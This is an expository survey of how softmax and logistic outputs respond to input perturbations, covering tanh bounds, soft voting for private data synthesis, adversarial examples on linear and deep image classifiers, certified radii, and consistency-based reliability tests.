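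The table below gives the largest gains for small changes at four points in a classifier with 1,000 classes. The last column compares the spread of the change in the logits with the total variation distance between the probabilities.

| Probabilities | Largest single change | Euclidean length | Spread to total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes with almost 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One class with 0.5, the rest equal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
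| All classes equal | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| One class with 0.998, another with almost 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Softmax is insensitive by all three measures when it saturates. When all the classes are tied, it is insensitive by the first two measures, but the third is at its maximum because a perturbation can still raise the logits of half the classes and lower those of the other half.

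Nair also tested the limit by making small random changes to softmax inputs in trained models. In the attention layers of language models, where softmax sets how much weight the model gives to each earlier token, the largest gain was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. The gains stayed well below 0.5 for the class logits of the image classifier ResNet-50, but this is weak evidence about the worst case, because random changes to many logits rarely point in the most damaging direction.

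### A limit for changes of any size

A Lipschitz constant gives a bound that grows in proportion to the change in the logits, so it is of little use for large changes. If every logit can move by 10, a gain of 1/2 gives a bound of 5 on the change in a probability, which can't be more than 1. A better bound levels off as the change in the logits grows.

Cohen and Fausti (2024) prove a limit of this kind in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*. They compare two probability distributions by dividing each outcome's new probability by its old one and taking the logarithm. The Hilbert distance, H, is the difference between the largest and smallest of these logarithms. With softmax, each logarithm equals the change in that class's logit minus a constant shared by all classes. The constant cancels when the logarithms are subtracted, so H equals the spread of the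 logit change, s.

Their theorem limits the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities to 2 tanh(H/4). Cohen and Fausti use the name "total variation" for this whole sum, and they note that most authors halve it. With the usual factor of one half, the result is

total variation distance ≤ tanh(s/4)

Cohen and Fausti's bound on how much probability can move doesn't depend on the number of classes. It depends on the spread of the logit changes, meaning the largest change minus the smallest. A spread of 0.1 can move at most 2.5% of the probability, a spread of 1 at most 24%, and a spread of 5 at most 85%. For small changes, an earlier bound by Atar and Zeitouni is more than three and a half times as large.

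A short proof reduces the many classes to two groups:

1. Put all the classes whose probability rises into group A and the rest into group B. The total variation distance is the amount by which the probability of A rises.
2. The odds of A against B are the summed exponentials of the logits in A divided by those in B. The change multiplies each term in A by at most e^(largest change) and each term in B by at least e^(smallest change).
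3. The odds of A therefore grow by a factor of at most e^s, which means that the logit of the whole group rises by at most s.
4. The probability of A follows the logistic curve. A rise of s in the logit does most when it runs from −s/2 to s/2, and it then adds σ(s/2) − σ(−s/2) = tanh(s/4).

The last step is the same calculation that gave a maximum change in probability of 84.8 percentage points for a logit move of 5 in the ten-feature logistic regression. Softmax with 100,000 classes has the same maximum when the spread s is 5, whether the probability moves between two classes or between two groups of 50,000. The change reaches this maximum if group A starts with a probability of σ(−s/2) and all its logits rise by s relative to the others.

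The limit is often close to the actual change when no class dominates. Raising the logit of "the" by 0.3 in the four-word example moves 6.9% of the probability, and the limit for a spread of 0.3 is 7.5%. With 10,000 classes whose logits each move by up to 0.05, the limit is 2.5%. A limit based on Euclidean length is much looser, because the change to the logits can have a length of 5, and the limit is half that length, which is more than the distance between any two probability distributions.

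The main weakness of the spread is that it counts every class equally, including those with almost no probability. In the three-class version of the film-review classifier, the exclamation mark's spread of 8.8 allows up to 98% of the probability to move. Most of that spread comes from "neutral". If "neutral" already had almost no probability, only the 0.4 change in the gap between "positive" and "negative" matters, and that can move at most 10%. This weakness matters even more for language models, where most tokens are very unlikely at any given point in a text.

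Cohen and Fausti also give a tighter limit that depends on the starting probabilities. They say the improvement can be negligible when there are many outcomes, because some group of them is likely to start close to the worst possible share. This is reasonable if no outcome is dominant, but it fails for a saturated classifier. If one class has a probability of 0.998, every group starts with either at least 0.998 or at most 0.002. A spread of 1 can move only 0.34% of the probability, compared with the 24% that the general limit allows.

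### A hard vote and a soft vote

*Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* applies the tanh limit to a practical choice between a hard decision and a softmax. The paper studies ways to produce artificial data that resemble a private dataset. In each round, every real record votes for the most similar artificial candidate. The program adds random noise to the vote totals to hide any one person's record, then keeps the candidates with many votes. The amount of noise depends on how much the totals could change if one record were slightly different, for example if a person were a few years older.

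With a hard vote, the record's entire vote goes to the nearest candidate. A small change to the record usually makes no difference to the totals. But if the change moves the record across the boundary between two candidates, one total falls by 1 and another rises by 1, which is a change of Euclidean length √2 no matter how small the move was.

With a soft vote, the record divides its vote by applying softmax to the negative distances, divided by a temperature τ. The largest possible change then follows in a few steps. Moving a record by a distance r changes its distance to any candidate by at most r, so each logit changes by at most r/τ. Some logits may rise while others fall, which gives a spread of at most 2r/τ and a total variation distance of at most tanh(r/2τ). Converting this to Euclidean length adds a factor of √2, so the vote changes by at most

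√2 × tanh(r/2τ)

This limit is always less than √2, is small when r is small compared with τ, and does not depend on the number of candidates. The paper also shows that no smaller limit is possible using only r and τ. With two candidates, a record that moves from one side of their midpoint to a point equally far on the other side changes its vote by exactly this amount. Adding very distant candidates barely changes the result.

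An illustration in the paper compares the hard and soft votes for the same set of moves, with τ = 0.5. Moves that stay within one candidate's region do not change the hard vote, but they change the soft vote by 0.06 to 0.09. Moves that cross a boundary change the hard vote by 1.41 and the soft vote by about 1.2. Softmax therefore makes the jump at the boundary smaller but introduces small changes within each region.

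This trade is worthwhile if the noise has to cover the worst case, because some permitted move crossed a boundary in every round the researchers checked. In a test on census records where the policy protected changes in age of up to seven years, the soft vote at a temperature of 0.03 needed only 31% as much noise as the hard vote. When the policy also covered attributes such as a yes-or-no income label, which can't change by a small amount, the figure rose to 99.75%. The soft vote also makes it harder to tell which candidate is best, because it divides each vote among several. It produced more accurate data than the hard vote when strong privacy required a lot of noise, but less accurate data when weaker privacy required little.

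## Linear classifiers of digits and photographs under worst-case perturbation

The limits on the logistic function and softmax assume a given change in the logits. The maximum size of that change depends on the weights and the number of inputs. It is simplest to measure in linear classifiers, because each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. Researchers have tested linear classifiers with two, ten and a thousand classes.

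### Handwritten digits, two classes and ten

Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, which gives a classifier 784 inputs. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and it mislabelled 1.6% of the images. They then used the fast gradient sign method to change every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), which raised the error rate to 99%.

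The attack pushes every image's logit towards the wrong class by the same amount, 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. An image keeps its correct label only if its logit was originally further than that from zero, and only 1% of the digits met this condition. The shape of the logistic curve does not affect this count.

Softmax regression, which has one weighted sum per class, did no better at classifying all ten digits. With the same change of 0.25 per pixel, its error rate was 99.9% and its average confidence was 79.3%.

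These two results are a poor test of whether softmax is more fragile than the logistic function. The tasks differ, since a random guess would be wrong half the time on 3s and 7s and nine times out of ten on the full set. Goodfellow and colleagues also give no error rate for the ten-class model on unaltered images, and both models' error rates under attack are so close to 100% that neither could do much worse. The results do show that having ten classes doesn't protect a linear model from a change of this size.

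The change is large and would be obvious in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits.

### Why one perturbation cannot suit every class

With two classes, there is one logit to push and one best way to push it. With more classes, a label flips when some rival class j overtakes the true class y, so the attacker has to close the gap between their logits. A perturbation δ changes that gap by (w_j − w_y)·δ, where w_j and w_y are the two classes' weights. If no feature may change by more than ε, the gap can change by at most

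ε × (sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights)

and each rival generally needs a different δ to reach this maximum. Suppose that a classifier has two features, and that the weights are (0, 0) for the true class, (1, 1) for rival A and (1, −1) for rival B.

| Change to the two features | Gain of A on the true class | Gain of B on the true class |
|---|---|---|
| +ε, +ε | 2ε | 0 |
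| +ε, −ε | 0 | 2ε |
| +ε, 0 | ε | ε |

An attacker can raise one rival class's logit by the full amount or both rivals' logits by half as much. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that penalising the absolute size of the weights during training, a form of regularisation, overestimates the danger to softmax regression because it treats each class's logit as if an attacker could push it independently.

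The fast gradient sign method can therefore miss the worst case, even though every logit is linear. It follows the gradient of the training loss, which for softmax is the average of the directions w_j − w_y, with each rival weighted by its probability. If A and B are equally probable, their effects on the second feature cancel, and the method produces the last row of the table. If both rivals trail by 1.5ε, this change fails to flip the label, although either of the other two would. The 99.9% error rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, whereas the 99% for logistic regression is exact.

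An attacker can find the worst case for a linear model by computing the best perturbation for each rival class and keeping the most successful one. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses this idea for the hinge loss, which depends only on the strongest rival, and notes that the usual softmax loss has no closed formula for the worst case like the one for two classes.

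That loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and it can also mislead an attacker about whether the label has flipped. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two outcomes. With 1,000 nearly tied classes, the true class can still be the most probable at just above 0.001, which gives a loss of about 6.9. If the true class has a probability of 0.499 and another class has 0.501, the label is wrong but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first outcome and miss the error. This can't happen with two classes, where a higher loss always means that the logit has moved towards the wrong side.

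Having more classes still helps the attacker in one respect, because pushing the input into any one wrong class is enough. If the existing weights stay the same, adding a class can move the nearest boundary closer to the input but not farther away. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained nine neural networks on growing sets of digits, from just 0 and 1 to all ten. The networks became less robust as the number of classes grew, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. However, they always added the digits in numerical order, starting with 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart. The classes therefore became harder to distinguish as their number grew, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

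### A thousand kinds of photograph

The linear classifier in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* is much larger. Karpathy shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels with three color values per pixel, giving 12,288 inputs per photograph. With 1,000 classes, the model has 12.3 million weights. Its top prediction was correct for 3.0% of images, which is poor but 30 times better than chance.

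To make the model see a goldfish, Karpathy added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the image. How visible the change had to be depended on regularisation:

- With strong regularisation, the weights formed smooth patterns and accuracy was 1.6%. The altered images looked noticeably different from the originals.
- The most accurate model, at 3.0%, had noisier weights.
- With very weak regularisation, accuracy was 2.8%. The altered images were almost indistinguishable from the originals, yet the model had 100% confidence in the wrong class.

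Greater resistance came with lower accuracy only at the strong end of this range of regularisation. The model with the weakest regularisation was easy to fool and slightly less accurate than the best one. Karpathy judged the images by eye and reported no perturbation sizes, so the comparison is informal.

Karpathy argues that regularisation makes the weights smaller, so the image has to change more to move a score by a given amount. This explains the lower confidence but not the resistance to flips. Halving every weight and bias halves the effect of a perturbation on the scores, but it also halves the gap between scores that the perturbation has to close, so every label flips exactly where it did before. The relative sizes and signs of the weights must have changed too, as the smoother patterns suggest.

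### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that linear models are fragile because they have many inputs. Changing each input by ε can move the logit by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which equals ε × m × n if the n weights have an average absolute size of m. For a given m, this movement grows in proportion to n, even though no input changes by more than ε. Digital images often record each color in steps of 1/255 and discard anything finer, so a change smaller than one step should not affect a classifier's output. But with 12,288 inputs, a change of one step per input can move the logit by 48 times the average absolute weight. If that average is about 0.1, the logit can move by 5, which was enough to take the ten-feature logistic regression from 5% to 88%. With only ten inputs, the average absolute weight would have to be more than 120 to produce the same movement.

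Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the logit of an ordinary image also grows with n. If the weights and pixel values stay similar as the image gets larger, the logit and the change to it grow at the same rate, so larger images are no easier to attack. They tested this with linear support vector machines by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. The error rate on unperturbed digits was 2.7% at both sizes. To fool the classifier on 99% of the digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases when spread evenly.

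The objection is right about labels, but more inputs can still make the probability change more abruptly. Suppose that each feature in the ten-feature example appeared 100 times with the same weight. The original logit would be −300, and a change of 0.5 per feature would raise it to 200. The label would still flip when each feature had moved by 0.3, but the probability would rise from almost 0 to almost 1 around that point over a far smaller change per feature than in the original example.

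The enlarged digits also favor Tanay and Griffin's argument, because each new pixel repeats the evidence of its neighbors. If the new inputs were unrelated noise, their ordinary contributions to the logit would mostly cancel, but an attacker could still perturb every input to push the logit in the same direction.

Their second objection is that some linear problems have no adversarial examples, meaning no small changes that fool the classifier but not a person. They built two classes of 100-by-100 images. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right equally. The smallest change that brought a black image to the boundary turned its right half grey. Going further turned it white, so a person would agree with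 the new label. Linearity and a large number of inputs, here 10,000, are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

The linear explanation has a further problem with deep networks. The attack is based on the assumption that the network is almost linear near the image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more departures from linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

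### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin's alternative starts from the fact that real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can depend heavily on a direction in which images hardly vary without losing accuracy.

A simple case has two features. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second stays within 0.001 of zero. One classifier uses the first feature alone, and another adds ten times the second feature to the first. Both label every natural input correctly. Flipping the label of a typical input takes a change of length 1 for the first classifier but only about 0.1 for the second, because the weight on the second feature tilts the boundary close to the data.

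Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt of a classifier's boundary as the angle between the classifier's weights and the difference between the average images of the two classes. The angle is zero for a classifier that assigns each image to the nearer average. When it is close to a right angle, tiny perturbations are enough to change the label. In their mathematical example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings a typical input about six times closer to the boundary.

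They then trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation. The angle was 5% of a right angle at the strongest setting and 92% at the weakest. Accuracy on new digits was highest at intermediate strengths. With weak regularisation, the classifiers fitted the training images almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and their weights looked like random noise. Karpathy's three models follow the same pattern. Some tilt improves accuracy, and the rest comes from overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental details of its training images.

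Regularisation is only a partial remedy, because its effect depends on how the inputs are scaled. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the classifier's error rate fell to 1.2%, but the angle rose to 95% of a right angle even with regularisation. The rescaling had magnified pixels at the edge of the image that almost never vary. Whitening, a related method that rescales combinations of pixels, gave an error rate of 1.5% and adversarial perturbations about 10^−18 long. That length is so small partly because whitening also magnified rounding errors.

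### Input dimension in later work

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, agree that more inputs help the attacker, but find that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The difference comes from the size of the weights. Training usually starts from random weights with a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the output at a steady size however many inputs there are. An attacker who moves n inputs by ε each can then shift the output by about

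ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n

On an ordinary image, contributions with random signs mostly cancel. The output therefore doesn't grow, and Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio no longer holds.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this square-root growth for a wide range of networks before training, then tested whether it survives training. They enlarged small photographs from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels and trained a separate network for each size. The slopes of the loss still grew in line with √n. Also training the networks on attacked images weakened this growth and eventually eliminated it, but the networks lost some accuracy.

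Boundary tilting may reconcile this with the enlarged digits. In an image enlarged by copying pixels, each pixel always equals its copies, so the data have no variance in the directions that would make them differ. If a network gives the copies different weights, its boundary tilts along these directions, and only an attacker will exploit them. Regularisation tends to even out the weights, which would explain why Tanay and Griffin's regularised classifier was no more fragile on larger images.

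A newer test used photographs with real detail at every size. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three sets of images, shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest images to the largest, this measure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on pictures of food and more than 20 on identifying which AI system had made an image. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the square-root rule predicts a 39-fold fall if nothing else changes. Most of these networks had trained on attacked images, which may partly explain the smaller fall. But an ordinary ResNet-50 didn't follow the rule closely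 either. Its fall was at most about 2.5-fold on pictures of vegetable seeds, 8-fold on food and about 130-fold on AI-made images.

The same study casts doubt on a more general explanation, that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions for any classifier. Proofs of this claim assume that each class spreads fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimate that real classes occupy a share of that space that shrinks at least exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. With their estimates, the proofs' lower bound on the probability of finding an adversarial example falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. They leave open whether the effect they measured comes from the images or from the design of the networks.

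They also found that forcing a network to choose one particular class took a larger perturbation than causing an error of any kind, but the difference was smaller for larger images. With this many inputs, there is usually a small perturbation that produces whichever class the attacker picks.

### Ten sigmoids in place of softmax

Li and colleagues attribute part of the classifiers' vulnerability to the output function. Softmax probabilities must sum to one, so when the correct class loses probability, other classes must gain it. They removed this constraint by giving each class its own logistic function, and then chose the class with the highest output.

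The softmax network and the network with separate sigmoid outputs each had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 units and ten outputs, and both were trained on MNIST. Under the fast gradient sign method, the softmax network lost accuracy faster while the change per pixel was below about 0.1. Above that, the sigmoid network was less accurate. Its predictions also had lower confidence.

The difference in accuracy can't come directly from the output function. Softmax and separate sigmoids both preserve the order of the logits, so switching between them in a trained network would never change the predicted label. Li and colleagues also changed the training loss to suit each output function, which gave the two networks different weights. The change in loss could have altered the attack as well, since the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of a loss. They report only one network of each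 kind, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

A better design would use the same loss to attack both networks. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) does this while comparing several training losses. On MNIST, networks trained with some losses resisted the attack better than others, but all failed badly on medical images when each pixel could change by 8/255.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose a weak attack to keep the differences between networks visible. A network may then look robust only because the attack is poorly suited to it. This seems to have happened with a defense that replaces softmax with sigmoids and gives each class a code of several outputs. Its designers argued that softmax can express uncertainty only when logits are roughly equal. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) recounts this argument,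 then shows that an attacker can still produce confident errors. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an attack with a loss designed for this defense greatly reduced its robustness. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports a gain from a similar scheme with a different S-shaped output function, but that scheme also changes the loss and the outputs together.

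Li and colleagues' main conclusion about softmax is that linearity and the sum-to-one constraint do more harm together than either does alone. To test this, they replaced the final layer with one that has neither property and compares an image's features with stored patterns. The new networks kept more of their accuracy under strong attacks and became less confident. However, the new layer also changes the shape of the output function and the training loss. Separating the effects of linearity and the sum-to-one constraint would take four networks, one for each combination of having or lacking the two properties, all trained with the same loss as far as possible. Li and colleagues themselves rank the arrangement of the classes in image space as a more direct cause of adversarial examples, with factors such as the sum-to-one constraint mainly raising the confidence of the errors.

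The evidence on confidence is stronger because the output function affects confidence directly. Suppose that one class has a logit of −3 and the other nine have −8. Separate sigmoids give the leading class a probability of 0.05, which implies that the image is probably none of the ten digits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the lead of 5 gives the same class a probability of 0.94.

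Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to networks trained on MNIST and counted any probability above 0.5 as an error. A deep network with softmax made this error on 98% of the images, with an average confidence of 93%. With separate sigmoids instead of softmax, the figures were 68% and 88%. Softmax regression, a linear model, had an error rate of 60% and an average confidence of 71%, so on this test it was wrong less often than the deep network with sigmoids.

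## Deep image classifiers: how far an input lies from the boundary

A deep image classifier ends in a softmax regression, but its weighted sums run over features that the network computes, not over the pixels themselves. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, split such a network into a feature extractor h, which contains nearly all the layers, and a linear head, which produces the logits:

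z_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

In feature space, the boundary between two classes is flat, and an input's distance from it is easy to compute from the head's weights. But an attacker changes pixels, and a tiny pixel change in one direction may alter the features a lot while a large change in another has little effect. Unlike in a linear classifier, the same pixel change can also shift a logit gap by different amounts in different images, so the gap alone doesn't determine an image's distance from the boundary.

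### The distance to the nearest boundary

Take two classes, k and l, and write g for the gap z_k − z_l. A small change δ to the pixels turns the gap into approximately

g + ∇g · δ

where the gradient ∇g = ∇z_k − ∇z_l lists how fast the gap changes with each pixel. As with the weights of a linear classifier, a change of a given Euclidean length can move the gap by at most that length times ‖∇g‖. The shortest change that produces a tie therefore has a length of about

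|z_k − z_l| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_l‖

This is exact for a linear classifier. In the ten-feature logistic regression, it gives 3/3.16, or 0.95, which is the length of a 0.3 change in every feature.

With more than two classes, the boundary nearest to an input may not be the one between the top class and the class with the second-highest score. Suppose an image has just two pixels and class A has the highest score.

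| Class | Logit | Probability | Gradient of the logit | Gap to A | Length of the gap's gradient | Distance to the boundary with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.71 | (1, 5) | | | |
| B | 4 | 0.26 | (−1, 5) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.04 | (1, −5) | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

Class C has a probability of only 0.04, but its gap to A changes five times as fast as B's. Lowering the second pixel by 0.3 brings the logits of A and C to 3.5 each, while B's logit is 2.5. For B to tie with A instead, the first pixel has to fall by 0.5.

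In *DeepFool* (2015), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard turn this calculation into an attack. The program computes the distance to the estimated boundary of every rival class, moves the image to the nearest one, and recalculates the gradients, which change along the way. It repeats this until the label flips, usually in fewer than three steps. The change it finds may not be the shortest possible, so its length is an upper limit on the true distance.

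On ImageNet photographs, DeepFool needed an average change of 0.27% of the image's Euclidean length to fool CaffeNet and 0.19% to fool GoogLeNet. The fast gradient sign method needed changes 13 and 25 times as long, respectively. This comparison favors DeepFool because the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, which is an inefficient way to fool a network when changes are measured by Euclidean length. The fast gradient sign method also used a single step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measured the largest change to any pixel, on networks for digits and small photographs, the fast gradient sign method needed changes only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

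### A radius that no perturbation can beat

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because a better attack might find a shorter route. Guaranteeing a minimum distance requires a limit on how fast the logits can change anywhere. Suppose the network has a Lipschitz constant of L from pixels to logits, with changes in both measured by Euclidean length. This constant covers all the layers before softmax and is separate from softmax's own constant of 1/2.

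To flip the label, a perturbation must close the margin γ between the top two logits, or a larger gap to some other class. The shortest change to the logits that closes a gap of γ lowers the leader by γ/2 and raises the rival by γ/2, and its length is γ/√2. A perturbation of length ε changes the logits by at most Lε. Therefore no perturbation shorter than

γ / (√2 · L)

can change the label. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove the underlying inequality and point out that limiting the two logits separately would give the weaker constant 2 in place of √2. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits the link between margin and safe distance to Tsuzuku and colleagues and gives the radius as γ/L. That version is correct if L limits how fast the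 margin itself can change.

The guaranteed radius can be much shorter than the true distance. If the three-class example were linear everywhere, L would be about 8.7 and the radius would be 0.08, although the nearest boundary is 0.3 away. The formula combines the smallest gap, which belongs to B, with the fastest change in the logits, which mostly affects C. In a deep network, L must also be large enough to cover the point where the logits change fastest among all possible images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this kind of certificate as sound but not complete, meaning that a certified image is safe, but an image that fails certification may be safe too.

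### Large random noise and small chosen changes

People often test a classifier by adding random noise to its inputs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show why this can miss a boundary that is very close. They consider an input with n values at a distance ε from a flat boundary, and add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the input, where δ is at least ε. They prove that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

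½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

The boundary cuts a cap off the ball, and noise flips the label only if it lands in the cap. The cap fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(δ² − ε²). In n dimensions, volume grows with the nth power of the radius, so when n is in the thousands, even a slightly smaller ball has a negligible fraction of the original ball's volume.

A CIFAR-10 color image has 3,072 values. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and for random noise that part is typically 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, of the total length. If the noise is 5 times as long as the shortest change that flips the label, each draw has a probability of at most 3 × 10^−28 of flipping it. If it is 10 times as long as that change, the limit is about one in ten million. If the input is almost exactly on the boundary, however, noise of any size flips the label nearly half the time. Testing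 with random noise is therefore a good way to find inputs almost on the boundary, but it is likely to miss those a small but definite distance away.

To test this on trained networks, Sutton and colleagues attacked each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations on every image on which the attack succeeded. The table gives their results on test images. The last two columns show the share of those images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the label.

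| Images | Values per image | Fooled by the attack | Flipped by noise 5 times as long | Flipped by noise 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), two classes at a time | 784 | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs, two classes at a time | 2,700 | 77% | 5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes at a time | 3,072 | 90% | 3% | 41% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | not measured | 2.5% |
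| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | not measured | 1.4% |

The contrast is largest for the ImageNet networks, which have by far the most inputs. Random noise did not often change the predicted class, even with 1,000 possible classes.

The CIFAR-10 figures do not fit the theorem closely. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, 2,000 draws at 10 times the length should flip at most about 0.02% of images, but 41% flipped. Real boundaries are curved, and the attack probably overestimated the distance, since it searched in only one direction per image. If the true distance were 60% of the measured one, 2,000 draws would be more likely than not to include a flip. The 41% also includes every image that flipped at least once in 2,000 draws, so individual draws succeeded less often than that. In two examples from Sutton and colleagues, an image of a cat flipped in 83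 of the 2,000 draws and an image of an airplane in 4.

Adding random noise during training provided little defense. When the network was trained to tell airplanes from cars, raising the maximum noise per pixel value from 0.1 to 1 cut test accuracy from 96% to 84%. The attack still fooled the network on 74% of the images it classified correctly, down from 86%.

### Six mild changes as a test of reliability

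Kalita and Singh ask whether a prediction's stability under harmless changes shows anything about its correctness that softmax confidence doesn't already show. They apply six changes to each image: a rotation of two degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blurring and JPEG compression. Two quantities summarize the result:

- Label stability is the share of the six changes that leave the label the same.
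- Confidence deviation is the average change in the top probability, ignoring its sign.

The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation. If five of the six changes keep the label and the top probability moves by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90)/2, or 0.87.

Their theorem relies on the fact that the original logits and their changes completely determine both quantities. If correct and incorrect predictions respond to the six changes in the same way among images with the same original logits, the consistency score adds nothing to the best possible use of those logits. The theorem doesn't prove that the top probability alone is that best use, so comparing the two scores still requires an experiment.

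They ran 201 evaluations on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, the similar STL-10, photographs of scenes, and retinal scans. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Networks | Top probability | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the linear head trained on the task | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
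| Transformers, only the linear head trained on the task | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen varied networks, heads trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

The consistency score did worse than the top probability in every group and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change in the logits had an AUROC of only 0.515, so stability added little information beyond the margin. The size of the pixel change poorly predicted how many labels flipped. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the pixels half as much as brightening did but flipped 22% of the labels, compared with 3% for brightening.

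The same inequality between margin and logit change gives a guarantee that needs no Lipschitz constant. Kalita and Singh measured how far the six changes moved the logits of 1,000 separate images, which did not need labels. They multiplied each image's largest logit change by √2 and set a threshold so that 95% of the results fell below it. A new image is certified if its margin is above the threshold. If the image comes from the same source as the 1,000, the probability that it is certified and still flips is at most 5%. In practice, this happened for 0.02% of images, and for at most 0.3% in any run. The share of images certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. Unlike the Lipschitz certificate, this guarantee covers only the six changes and does not protect against an attacker.

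Consistency did help when the confidence itself was distorted. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10, where the networks were overconfident, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful single test because it removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Combining consistency with confidence gave a noticeable improvement only when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination to labelled examples of similar noise.

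The consistency score and the top probability differed most on attacks that push an image well past the boundary. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for the top probability. A value below 0.5 means the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones. An attacker who knew about the test could evade it by also making the new label stable. Detection then fell to 0.09 for changes of up to 4/255, but only 6% of these attacks still changed the label.

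Stable predictions can also be wrong. On the retinal scans, one network had a consistency score of 0.93 but an accuracy of 63%. It recognized only 12% of the scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its errors on them were as stable as its other predictions. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. Across all the networks tested this way, correcting the logits for such differences in frequency closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

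### What confidence reveals about distance

Softmax confidence indicates fairly well whether a prediction is correct, but it is an incomplete measure of how far the image is from the boundary. If the top probability p is above 0.5, no other class can have a probability above 1 − p, so the logit margin is at least ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.95 the margin is at least 2.9, which guarantees a distance of 2.1 if the logits' Lipschitz constant L is 1, but only 0.02 if L is 100. L cannot be determined from the probability. Rescaling the logits also changes the confidence without moving any boundary, and a low top probability can occur either because two classes are nearly tied or because many unlikely classes share the remaining probability.

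Akhavan Attar and colleagues assume that an input's distance from the boundary is proportional to its largest logit, which would avoid losing information to saturation. This can't be true in general, because adding the same amount to every logit raises the largest one without moving the boundaries. The margin stays the same in that case, but it is a reliable guide to distance only if images with larger margins are farther from the boundary.

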